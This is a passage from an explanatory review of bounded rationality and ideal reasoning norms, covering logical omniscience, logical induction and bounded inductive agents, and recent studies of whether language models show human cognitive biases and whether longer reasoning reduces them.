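A fair test would estimate the cost of thinking from one task and use it to predict behaviour in another, or change the rewards and see whether people think for as long as the theory predicts. Some predictions of this kind have succeeded. When Lieder and his colleagues had a computer work out the best strategies for choosing between gambles, it found one that nobody had described before, which is to look only at what each gamble pays in the most likely outcome and take the first that pays enough. A later experiment found that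 people use this strategy in the situations where it is best. This is much stronger evidence than a cost chosen to fit known results, because the researchers derived the strategy before they looked for it in people.

Lieder and Griffiths are less clear about whether resource rationality is a norm. At one point they describe it as a tool for modelling the mind, and deny that it is a new standard for assessing people's judgements. Elsewhere they call it a more realistic normative standard, and suggest that "cognitive bias" should mean a departure from resource rationality instead of from logic or probability theory. They partly reconcile these positions by saying that a heuristic derived from resource rationality can serve as a norm only once experiments have established the person's real limits. For most of the biases they discuss, researchers have not yet established those limits, and until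 they do, a good fit between model and behaviour doesn't show that people are reasoning as well as they can.

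## Do ideal norms apply to a reasoner that cannot meet them?

Lieder and Griffiths judge people by a standard that takes human limits into account. Many philosophers would rather keep the ideal standard and accept that nobody meets it, but they have to explain how a norm can apply to people who can't follow it.

### Certainty about every logical truth

Probability theory requires people to give every logical truth a probability of 1, however complicated it is, and to give logically equivalent statements the same probability. Someone who fully met these requirements could be unsure about tomorrow's weather but would be certain of the answer to every arithmetic problem. They would be logically omniscient, which means knowing everything that follows from what they already accept.

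In 1967 Leonard Savage, who had defended the independence axiom against Allais, considered a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi. The digit follows from the definition of pi, so the theory requires a probability of 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the other nine. To comply, the person would have to compute the digit, even if this cost more than the prize. Most people would instead give each digit a probability of one tenth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Savage wondered whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking. He suspected that trying to do so would lead to a paradox, but couldn't prove it.

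In 1983, I. J. Good proposed a solution in which you imagine an accomplice who knows the digit of pi but won't tell you. You can be uncertain about what the accomplice knows without breaking the laws of probability. According to the encyclopedia, however, this replaces a question about pi with a guessing game about the accomplice.

### How long would it take to check your beliefs?

Even avoiding contradiction is hard, as the philosopher Christopher Cherniak showed in 1986. One way to check a set of beliefs for consistency is with a truth table, which has a line for every combination of true and false. Each additional independent statement doubles the number of lines. Ten statements need 1,024 lines, 20 need about a million, and 138 need about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. Cherniak imagined a computer that could check each line in the time light takes to cross a proton. With 138 statements, it would not finish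 in 20 billion years, his figure for the age of the universe.

Truth tables are slow, and modern programs can often check thousands of statements in seconds by ruling out many lines of the table at once. But no known method is quick in every case, and people have far more than 138 beliefs.

Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, had already asked how rational a creature must be to have beliefs at all. We predict what people will do by assuming they act on their beliefs. To find out where an opponent has hidden a photograph, Sherlock Holmes has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire". Holmes expects the opponent to run in and rescue the photograph, which he couldn't expect of someone who never drew conclusions. But if having beliefs required drawing every useful conclusion, nobody would have beliefs. In 1981 no mathematician knew whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every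 even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, followed from the axioms of arithmetic. It would be silly to conclude that they didn't believe the axioms.

Cherniak concluded that a believer must make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that seem useful. Under his similar minimal consistency condition, a person would eliminate some, but not necessarily all, of the inconsistencies that arose in their beliefs.

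Some failures are unavoidable if memory is to work quickly. In *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* (1983), Cherniak describes a man who lights a match to see whether a petrol tank is empty. He knows that flames ignite petrol and that his match has a flame. But he has stored one belief with ways of starting fires and the other with ways of seeing in the dark, so he never thinks of them together. Searching his whole memory first would have been safer, but a person who always did that would never act.

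The minimal condition is very easy to meet. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who eliminated a few inconsistencies, and only on Tuesdays, would satisfy it. Cherniak meant it as a test of whether someone has beliefs, and he proposed a stricter standard for how people should reason. They should make all the sound inferences that are feasible for them and seem useful, given their beliefs and desires. The man with the match is rational enough to have beliefs, but he fails the stricter standard because the inference was easy and his life depended on it.

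The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that logic alone doesn't settle what anyone should believe next. Suppose you believe that the bakery opens every Monday and that today is Monday, but you find it shut. Your two beliefs and what you see can't all be true, but no rule of logic determines whether you are wrong about the day or about the bakery. You also shouldn't believe everything that follows from your beliefs. If it is raining, it follows that it is raining or the moon is made of cheese, but there is no point in adding such conclusions to your beliefs. So even someone who knew every logical consequence of their beliefs would need some further principle for changing their mind.

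### "Ought" implies "can"

The standard argument against ideal norms is short:

1. If people ought to do something, they can do it.
2. People can't be certain of every logical truth or keep all their beliefs consistent.
3. So it isn't true that people ought to do these things.

The first premise is plausible for actions. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a ten-ton truck has pinned Abe to the ground. Beth can't lift the truck, so she has no duty to, though perhaps she ought to phone for help.

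The premise is less plausible for beliefs. Richard Feldman and Earl Conee argued in 1985 that a belief can be the one that best fits a person's evidence even if that person is unable to form it. For instance, a mother may be psychologically unable to believe that her son is guilty of a crime, even when her evidence strongly supports it. Feldman and Conee also mention teachers who set a standard for an A that most students can't reach. But some students do reach it, and according to the encyclopedia, a teacher who gave an A only for a proof that 0 = 1 would be unreasonable. The mother's case has a similar weakness, because other people can believe that her son is guilty, whereas nobody can be logically omniscient.

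David Christensen gives a better reply in *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004). He treats coherence as an ideal for evaluating beliefs and denies that it requires anyone to do anything. A man who is certain that he is Napoleon may be unable to stop believing it, but we can still call his belief irrational. On this view, the argument's conclusion may be true, but it doesn't refute the ideal. However, an ideal that requires nothing of anyone also provides no guidance. Cherniak thought that people who tried to make all their beliefs consistent would be irrational, since they nearly always have something better to do.

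Carr (2022), in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, defends the study of such ideals. She distinguishes ideal epistemology, which studies pure rationality apart from human limits, from non-ideal epistemology, which studies norms that most people can meet most of the time. She thinks the ideal norms apply to human beings even though we fail to satisfy them. One objection is that this changes the meaning of "rational", since we ordinarily call plenty of people rational. But we also call tables flat, although no table is perfectly flat, and we need some idea of perfect flatness to say which of two tables is flatter. Another advantage of ideal norms is that nobody has to decide whose limits they should allow for, such as those of a tired person, an average adult or a brilliant logician.

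*Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026), a reply to Carr, argues that philosophers must check whether results about ideal reasoners also hold for non-ideal reasoners. Sometimes they don't. An ideal reasoner never needs to check her arithmetic, but an ordinary person who copied her would make more mistakes.

### Measuring the distance from the ideal

An ideal is more useful if people benefit from getting closer to it. Julia Staffel argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) that they do, and that we can measure how far they are from it.

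Suppose a man is 0.6 confident that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 confident that it won't. The two numbers should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2. If he bets accordingly, he will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. He will have spent $1.20 to get back $1, whatever the weather.

We can also measure his accuracy by assigning 1 to each true statement and 0 to each false one, squaring the difference between that number and his confidence in the statement, and adding the squares. The table compares his present beliefs with three alternatives.

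| Confidence in rain | Confidence in no rain | Certain loss | Error if it rains | Error if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 20 cents | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 10 cents | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | None | 1.62 | 0.02 |

If he lowers both numbers to 0.55, he is still incoherent, but he loses less money and is more accurate whether or not it rains. So he benefits from getting closer to coherence even if he never reaches it. However, if he switched to 0.1 and 0.9, as in the last row, he would be perfectly coherent but much less accurate if it rained. Staffel therefore claims these benefits only for people who move towards coherence by a suitable route.

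This approach works less well for Savage's digit. Suppose the digit is 7. Someone who is certain of this because 7 is her lucky number has the same belief about the digit as a logically omniscient reasoner, while someone who gives each digit a probability of one tenth is far from that ideal. Yet the second person has reasoned better. Distance from the ideal is therefore a poor measure of reasoning when nobody has worked out the ideal answer.

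### Judging the inquiry instead of the belief

The philosopher David Thorstad takes up Simon's idea of procedural rationality. He thinks we should spend less time judging people's beliefs and more judging how they inquire. He summarises his book on the subject in *Inquiry under bounds* (2024), a series of posts on The Brains Blog.

Thorstad treats inquiry as an activity like any other. The right inquiry is the one that promotes the most value, and a rational inquirer is one who responds properly to reasons. A rational inquirer can therefore make the wrong choice, as when someone sensibly decides not to read a dull-looking letter that turns out to contain news of an inheritance.

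Thorstad also thinks that a good theory must account for trade-offs and stakes, so that, other things being equal, people should think quickly about small matters and slowly about important ones. Good's and Russell's theories of when to stop thinking imply the same. Thorstad uses his theory to defend some well-known biases. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a discussion of the book, he thinks anchoring can be rational for someone who has little information and few chances to get more.

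Someone who accepts all this can still accept ideal norms for belief. Thorstad, in *Inquiry and the epistemic*, argues that what to believe and how to inquire are different questions, with different norms. A person may be right not to compute the digit and still have beliefs that fall short of the ideal, just as someone may be right to skip the gym and still be unfit. But someone who decides not to compute the digit must also decide how to bet on it. One tenth seems the right probability for each possible digit, and neither the ideal of omniscience nor the advice not to compute explains why.

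### Norms that a computer can meet

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues proposed an explanation called logical induction. They imagine a reasoner that each day sets prices between $0 and $1 for shares in a growing number of mathematical statements. A share pays $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false, so the price serves as the reasoner's probability. The traders buying and selling at these prices are all the betting strategies that a computer can carry out reasonably quickly. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

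Suppose the reasoner will pay 20 cents for a share that pays $1 if a particular remote digit of pi is 7, and it offers the same price for one such digit after another. A trader can sell it a share each time. If one digit in ten is a 7, the trader pays out 10 cents per share on average and keeps the other 10, so the trader's profits grow without limit. To be a logical inductor, the reasoner must lower its price towards 10 cents, unless there is a quick way to predict the digits. For the same reason, it can't keep paying 60 cents for a share in a statement and 60 cents for a share in its denial.

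Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this standard, though the one they described is far too slow to use. They also proved that any logical inductor's probabilities eventually satisfy the laws of probability, and that the inductor can learn to assign high probabilities to a series of theorems before anyone has proved them one by one.

Logical induction sets a standard for beliefs, and Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) set a similar one for choices in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. They were also worried about a problem that faster computers wouldn't solve. Suppose an agent can take either a guaranteed 0.5 or a box. The box contains 1 if the agent's own program chooses the 0.5, and nothing otherwise. If a logically omniscient agent knows that it will take the 0.5, it also knows that the box contains 1, so it takes the box. If it knows that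 it will take the box, it also knows that the box is empty, so it takes the 0.5. Either way, its choice contradicts what it was supposed to know.

Their agent faces a long series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option and estimates its reward, which is a number from 0 to 1. It also considers hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and predicts a reward. The agent is rational if it meets two requirements:

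- In the long run, its estimates are no higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis goes on predicting more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its recommendations, and the rewards in these tests fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

In other words, the agent mustn't exaggerate, and it needs good evidence to go on ignoring a hypothesis that predicts something better.

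An agent might face a series of choices between a remote binary digit of pi, which pays 0 or 1, and a known sum x that changes each time. One hypothesis always recommends the known sum and predicts x. It is never wrong, so the agent can't keep ignoring it, and the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and predicts 0.49. If nobody can predict the digits, following this recommendation earns 0.5 on average, so tests will never discredit the hypothesis. The same is true for any prediction below 0.5. The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least 0.5 or x, whichever is higher, and because the agent mustn't exaggerate, it must earn that much on average. It can do so only by nearly always taking the digit when x is below 0.5 and the known sum when x is above 0.5. A sensible person would do the same, and the agent can learn to do it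 without knowing any of the digits.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that such agents do at least as well in the long run as any guaranteed payoff they can quickly identify. In the puzzle about the box, they learn to take the 0.5. The agents can run on real computers, but they always need slightly more computing time than the limit set for the hypotheses they consider. When two of these agents play a game against each other, they may learn to cooperate, but they may also settle into almost any other pattern that gives each more than it could secure alone.

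### Why the long run is not enough

Both theories describe what happens as the number of days or decisions grows without limit. An agent could choose badly in its first trillion decisions and still meet both requirements for rational choice, because the effect of any finite number of mistakes on an average shrinks toward zero.

The way Oesterheld and colleagues construct their agent shows how long the wait can be. Before each decision, the agent holds an auction among the hypotheses. Each one bids the reward it predicts, up to the amount in its account, and the winner pays its bid, determines the choice and collects the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so that even one with an empty account will be able to bid again. In one schedule they suggest, hypothesis number i receives

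1/(n × i²) in round n

Suppose the first hypothesis on the list reliably earns 0.4 and the tenth would reliably earn 0.5. The tenth can't win an auction until it has saved more than 0.4. With this schedule, that takes about 10¹⁷ rounds, or more than 4,000 years at a million rounds a second. If a second agent's allowance shrinks with the square root of n instead of with n, it takes about 430 rounds. The second agent learns much faster here, but it also spends more on testing bad hypotheses. Both agents are rational by the theory's standard, which gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

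*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) similarly criticises logical induction for giving no useful estimate of how much computing a reasoner will need for a particular task. Bounded optimality avoids this weakness because it counts everything a program does on a given machine, but usually nobody can find the best program. Oesterheld and colleagues can construct their agents, but guarantee good behaviour only in the limit. Logical induction and Oesterheld and colleagues' norm both allow any finite run of bad answers, so nobody can use either to show that a person or a machine has reasoned badly so far.

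## Do language models share human biases, and does longer reasoning remove them?

Researchers have mostly tested how well language models reason by giving them the puzzles that psychologists gave people. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022), Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz reported that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, made the usual human mistake about Linda the bank teller but got roughly the right answer to the problem about the Blue and Green cabs. In 2023, Thilo Hagendorff and two colleagues found that the human-like errors of earlier models had mostly disappeared in ChatGPT. Dolan (2024), in *Early AI models exhibit human-like errors but ChatGPT-4 outperforms humans*, reported that the newer models could do better than people on reasoning tasks.

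The improvement was uneven. *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023) reports a test in which ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, was given a description of a woman and asked whether she was more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. ChatGPT chose the longer option in 18 of 20 trials, and people chose it in 10 of 20. Some of these answers may be due to a long-known ambiguity in this type of question, since "an artist" can suggest an artist who doesn't like to read.

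### Has the model seen the question before?

A model can get a famous puzzle right because the puzzle and its solution were in its training data. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a test of Jev, an AI model for making decisions, on two versions of a problem like the Linda problem. In both, Jev had to pick which was more likely, that someone had a certain job or that they had that job and belonged to an activist group. It was right all 500 times on the original version and wrong all 500 times on an edited one.

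The obvious explanation is that Jev recognised the original problem, though the edit may also have made it easier to get wrong. Asking two questions 500 times each can't show how often Jev makes this mistake in general. But a model's correct answer to the well-known version is poor evidence that it will apply the rule elsewhere.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, largely avoided this problem by writing most of the questions from scratch. The models included GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, all much newer than those in the early studies. In one question about base rates, one person in 100 is a real case, and a test detects 90 per cent of real cases but also gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of everyone else. The chance that a positive result is correct is then 0.009/0.108, or about 8 per cent. All the models,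 including Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B, came close to the right answers on questions like this. Jhang also filled the gaps in the Harvard question by explaining what a positive result meant and stating that the person was chosen at random.

Another question described Tomasz, a keen hiker who writes down every species of bird he sees. The models estimated how likely he was to drive a long-haul truck, and how likely he was to drive one and belong to a birdwatching club. Jhang presented such statements sometimes in separate conversations and sometimes together. In GPT-6.1, Claude and Gemini, separating them raised the longer statement's estimated probability by 2 to 3 percentage points relative to the shorter one's, which made the models slightly less coherent. Even with the statements separated, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at its high reasoning setting rated the longer one less probable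 on average, consistent with the laws of probability.

### How GPT-5 compares with people

Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, gave GPT-5 questions that 553 Americans had answered shortly before the 2020 presidential election, about how likely Joe Biden or Donald Trump was to win particular states. People gave a combination, such as Trump winning both Ohio and Missouri, a higher probability than one of its parts in 58.5 per cent of cases, compared with 18.8 per cent for GPT-5. In more than a third of the human errors, people gave the combination a higher probability than both of its parts, which GPT-5 almost never did.

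The rule is not in dispute here, but the test is sensitive to small errors. If Trump was popular enough to win Michigan, he would almost certainly win Missouri too. The probability of his winning both states should therefore be only slightly lower than the probability of his winning Michigan, so an error of a point or two is enough to count as a fallacy.

Imannezhad and colleagues also told GPT-5 to answer as a particular American, such as a 54-year-old woman from Ohio with a bachelor's degree, and to give its first impression. They let it see only its seven most recent answers and told it to pretend not to know who had won. The 18.8 per cent error rate therefore comes from a model imitating a hurried person, and could be lower under ordinary conditions. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports conjunction error rates on 50 English questions of zero for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini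 3 Flash, 5 per cent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and 10 per cent for Mistral Large.

Other laws of probability are less famous than the conjunction rule, and models may have had less practice with them. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven leading models on the law of total probability. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of rain, and a bus is late 40 per cent of the time in rain and 20 per cent of the time when it is dry. The chance that it will be late is then

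0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3

Someone who accepts the first three figures but puts the last at 0.45 is incoherent. The models differed in coherence by a factor of about 4.5. On some questions a model stayed incoherent however long it reasoned, which was a sign that its answers were also wrong. Incoherence in these models therefore at least helps to identify inaccurate answers, although Gigerenzer doubted that it does people much harm.

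### Rational beliefs and human preferences

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that newer and larger models gave more rational answers to questions about beliefs, but more human-like answers to questions about preferences. They put 16 classic questions, 100 times each, to twelve models from 2023 and 2024, which are now old. The table gives the results for the most advanced large model from each of four companies.

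| Model | Belief questions with mostly rational answers | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 | 4 of 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 of 10 | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5 of 10 | 3 of 6 |

The older Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to only two belief questions, and the older Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to only one preference question.

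One of the preference questions comes from Kahneman and Tversky. In the first version, you receive $1,000 and then choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of winning another $1,000 or nothing. In the second version, you receive $2,000 and then choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Either way, you are choosing between a certain $1,500 and an even chance of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option in the first version and the gamble in the second.

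Switching between the certain option and the gamble is a framing effect and hard to defend, but Bini and colleagues count an answer as rational only if the model takes the certain option both times. If it gambles both times, they put the answer in a third category, "other". This scoring is stricter than expected utility theory, which allows a person to like risk, but it makes little difference to the overall pattern because few answers fell into that category.

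All 16 questions came from published research, so the models may have memorized the standard answers to the belief questions. To check the pattern on new material, Bini and colleagues also had six of the models forecast randomly generated series of numbers. The three smaller models overestimated how much each number depended on the one before, as people do. The three larger models estimated it fairly accurately, so memorization can't explain all of the improvement in beliefs. However, the larger models also overestimated it when forecasting five steps ahead.

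Bini and colleagues conjecture that language models' preferences became more human-like because companies increasingly train them on people's ratings of the models' answers. The models may also have learned these preferences from books and articles that describe what most people choose.

### Bias and the number of reasoning tokens

If reasoning tokens work like human reflection, a model should become less biased as it uses more of them. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested this prediction with 30 management scenarios from a benchmark by Simon Malberg and colleagues. Malberg's team had tested 20 models for 30 biases and found human-like biases across them.

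Kraishan chose five scenarios for each of six biases. Besides anchoring, framing, loss aversion and availability, these were confirmation bias, which is favouring evidence for what one already believes, and escalation of commitment, which is putting more money into a failing project because of what one has already spent. Each scenario has two versions, which should differ only in something irrelevant, such as an arbitrary number. The model answers by choosing from 7 or 11 numbered options. Its bias score is

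s = k × (average answer with the irrelevant detail − average answer without it) / (number of options − 1)

Here k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's. If an arbitrary high number shifts the average answer from option 5 to option 6.6 on an 11-point scale, the score is 1.6/10, or 0.16.

The seven models were Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without reasoning, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning relative DeepSeek-V3, and two versions of Qwen3, one of them a reasoning model. Kraishan ran each version of each scenario ten times under every setting, making 12,350 calls in all. The settings for the reasoning models were limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens. The table gives the average number of tokens the models used per answer.

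| Token limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Only Claude kept to the limits and used more tokens as the limits rose. GPT-5.1 used the same number of tokens under every limit above zero, and the other two models often ignored the limit. Because the requested limits mostly didn't change how much the models thought, comparing bias across those limits would have revealed little about the effect of longer reasoning.

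Kraishan therefore compared bias with the number of tokens each model actually used, and found that no model became reliably less biased as it used more. Reasoning models were also no less biased than their non-reasoning counterparts. On average, their bias scores were 0.03 further from zero, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Claude and GPT-5.1 are the most direct comparison, because the same model answered with and without reasoning.

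Only anchoring went in the human direction.

| Bias | Average score | How consistent was it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.16 | Positive in all seven models and reliable across scenarios |
| Framing | −0.34 | Negative in all seven models and reliable across scenarios |
| Loss aversion | −0.59 | Negative in all seven models, but not reliable across scenarios |
| Confirmation bias | −0.14 | Negative in all seven models, but not reliable across scenarios |
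| Escalation of commitment | −0.07 | Negative in all seven models, but not reliable across scenarios |
| Availability | −0.04 | Negative in six models, and too small to be sure of |

A negative score isn't necessarily good, because a model whose answers shift in the opposite direction from people's is still responding to something that should make no difference. Kraishan suggests that companies may have trained models so heavily to give "rational" answers that the models overcorrect. The benchmark has also been public since 2024, so some models may have learned from it or from discussions of the biases it tests.

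The largest score, for loss aversion, may not measure a mistake. Kraishan counts every shift between the two versions as a bias, on the grounds that both contain the same relevant information. But Kraishan also says that someone who maximised expected value would show the same reversal on the loss-aversion questions. If so, the two versions of those questions aren't equivalent, and the score counts a standard rational answer as an extreme bias.

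Anchoring raises a similar doubt, because a number in a business scenario can look like a hint. To separate bias from reasonable use of a hint, Jhang told models that a number came either from a random generator or from a reliable source. On Jhang's scale, 0 means that the number has no effect on a model's estimates, and 1 means that the estimates move as far as the numbers do. With random numbers, GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 stayed close to 0, while Qwen3-8B scored about 0.95, which is clearly an error. GPT-6.1 is harder to judge because it could already answer many of the questions correctly, which makes an anchor less likely to affect its estimates.

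Kraishan's study is too small to settle whether reasoning reduces bias. It used five scenarios per bias, so one or two unusual scenarios can change a result. Average reasoning length never exceeded about 800 tokens for Claude, 225 for GPT-5.1 or 3,400 for any model, so the study doesn't show what much longer reasoning would do. Other findings on anchoring are mixed. According to Jhang, two teams found less anchoring in reasoning models, while a third found that stronger GPT models stayed anchored even when told to reason step by step or to ignore the anchor.

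The scores can also change when the scenario comes up mid-conversation. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, put a user's message before scenarios from the same benchmark. When the message contained biased reasoning, six of eight older models, such as Llama 3.1, became more biased than with no message. Even a neutral message increased bias in seven of the eight. Testing models with a single question and no earlier conversation may therefore understate how biased they are in ordinary use.

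### Shopping agents and nudges

In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) studied how models act on someone's behalf by sending 3,600 AI agents to a simulated online supermarket to buy food for a meal with friends. The agents ran on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Half had reasoning switched off and half had it set to high. Each agent chose between two products in each of six categories, for a total of 21,600 choices.

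A nudge is a change in presentation that steers a choice without ruling out any option. A third of the agents saw the products without a nudge. For another third, the shop had preselected one product in each category. For the rest, it labelled one product as having the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers varied which product got the nudge, so an agent that ignored nudges would choose the nudged product half the time.

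| | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | about 50% | about 50% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Product with the highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

Reasoning weakened the nudge towards the preselected product and strengthened the nudge towards the top-rated one. Halimeh and colleagues measure both effects as changes in the odds, meaning the number of times an agent chose the favoured product for each time it didn't. High reasoning multiplied the odds of keeping the preselected product by 0.51 (95 per cent credible interval 0.41 to 0.62) and the odds of choosing the top-rated product by 1.71 (1.26 to 2.20). Despite its large ratio, the second effect amounts to only about two more choices in every hundred.

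The models behind these averages differed widely. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 84 per cent of the time without reasoning and 48 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance, with it. GPT-5.4-mini chose the top-rated product 91 per cent of the time without reasoning and 99 per cent with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always chose the top-rated product, with or without reasoning.

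Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning changes which influences affect an agent but doesn't make it more robust. Reasoning may also have improved the agents' choices. The user had asked for the agent's preferred products without saying what mattered. Customer ratings are some evidence of quality, while a preselected product may be no better than the other one. An agent that learned to ignore preselection and follow ratings would be using the available information sensibly, and would produce the same pattern.

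Jhang's results fit this explanation. When a question said that someone had set a default at random, no model showed a confirmed preference for it, but they all gave a lot of weight to advice from an independent adviser who had looked at the person's circumstances. The experiment didn't test whether agents can recognise false ratings, which would matter a great deal for agents that choose the top-rated product 98 per cent of the time.

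### When reasoning helps and when it hurts

Reasoning helps with some judgements under uncertainty. In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) gave people and models a task that separated collecting evidence from drawing a conclusion from it. Extended reasoning greatly improved the models' conclusions. Another account of the work, *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs*, reports that extended reasoning only slightly improved the models' choice of what evidence to collect. A model that reasons for longer may therefore draw better conclusions from evidence that is still poorly chosen.

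Jhang found that the kind of reasoning also matters. In one experiment, four models without a separate reasoning stage, including Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma 4, answered base-rate problems in three ways.

| Instruction | Average distance from the right answer |
|---|---|
| Give one estimate | 5.1 percentage points |
| Work through the arithmetic first | 0.8 points |
| Give several estimates, with a weight for each | 10.5 points |

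Telling the models to work through the arithmetic almost eliminated the errors, but asking for several weighted estimates doubled them. The arithmetic instruction also removed a framing effect. The models' estimates had differed depending on whether a question gave success rates or failure rates, and the average difference fell from about 9 points to zero. Nearly all the error on these framing questions had come from Gemma 4, so the framing result provides little evidence about the other three models.

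A model can calculate the answers to these problems, whereas Kraishan's management scenarios mostly call for judgement. This may be why writing more helped so much with these problems but not with the scenarios. A model can divide 0.009 by 0.108 without relying on the intuition that misleads people, but a manager has no such calculation for deciding how much weight to give a colleague's estimate.

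Long chains of reasoning can also make decisions worse on tasks where deliberation is counterproductive, according to research by Liu and others cited by Halimeh and colleagues. That research predates the models of 2026. Jhang's weighted estimates show that some newer models can still lose accuracy by writing more, although listing several estimates isn't the same as reasoning step by step.

Specific instructions sometimes work better than more thinking. Kraishan told models to repeat every number in an anchoring scenario before answering, and this reduced anchoring in all five scenarios. But the average reduction was only 0.015, about a tenth of the effect, and could be due to chance.

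General warnings about bias have mixed results. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, which chose the first option on a list 77 to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent by chance. Warnings greatly reduced this tendency but slightly lowered accuracy on a set of problems that included anchoring and base rates. Bini and colleagues got a small improvement by telling models to think like a rational investor. When they added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings about risky choices and told the models to avoid the mistakes it described, rational answers to three questions about such choices fell by about 29 per cent.

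## Do reasoning models deliberate as people do, and spend effort where it pays?

Computer scientists borrowed the labels System 1 and System 2 from psychology, and have applied them to similar machines in opposite ways. Bengio (2019), in *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, a talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, classed the deep learning of the time as System 1 and future deep learning as System 2. Today's language models are also products of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, but Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calls them "quintessential System 2 machines".

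Bengio used "System 1 tasks" to mean things people do intuitively, mostly perception. His System 2 tasks included reasoning, planning and working out causes. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, give the example of a driver who chats to a passenger on the way home until a road block forces her to concentrate. They think deliberate thought deals with only a few things at a time, usually in words, and relies on intuition to suggest possible solutions.

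In *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, Booch, Fabiano and colleagues (2020) drew a "very loose parallel" between System 1 and machine learning, and between System 2 and programs that use logic, search and explicit symbols. A reasoning model learns from data, so it falls under their System 1, even though it does the kind of work Bengio assigned to System 2. Booch and colleagues also suggested that a machine might switch from fast to slow thinking when the fast method finds no answer, when a mistake would be dangerous, or when someone will want an explanation.

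When language models began to write out their reasoning, researchers often described the change as a move from System 1 to System 2, as *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) does. Roitman instead draws the line between all language models, which produce text one token at a time, and small models that make a decision in a single step, often within 70 milliseconds. By that standard, a language model that immediately answers "ten cents" to the bat-and-ball problem is already using System 2.

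### Does a reasoning model fit the definition of Type 2?

A better test than speed is the definition of Type 2 thinking that Evans and Stanovich settled on.

| Feature of Type 2 thinking | Does a reasoning model have it? |
|---|---|
| Depends on working memory (defining) | Partly. It often needs its written steps, but it can look back at thousands of tokens |
| Supports hypothetical thinking (defining) | It writes out suppositions and rejects them, as a person might |
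| Slow | Usually, since more tokens take more time |
| Conscious | Nobody knows |
| Follows rules | Often in arithmetic and logic, less clearly elsewhere |
| Correct by the usual norms | More often on calculations, but not reliably on tests of bias |

There is good evidence that models need to write out their steps for some tasks. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, gave logic puzzles to DeepSeek-V3, which has no separate reasoning stage but can still write out its steps. When they made it give only the answer, its accuracy quickly fell to chance or zero as the puzzles got bigger.

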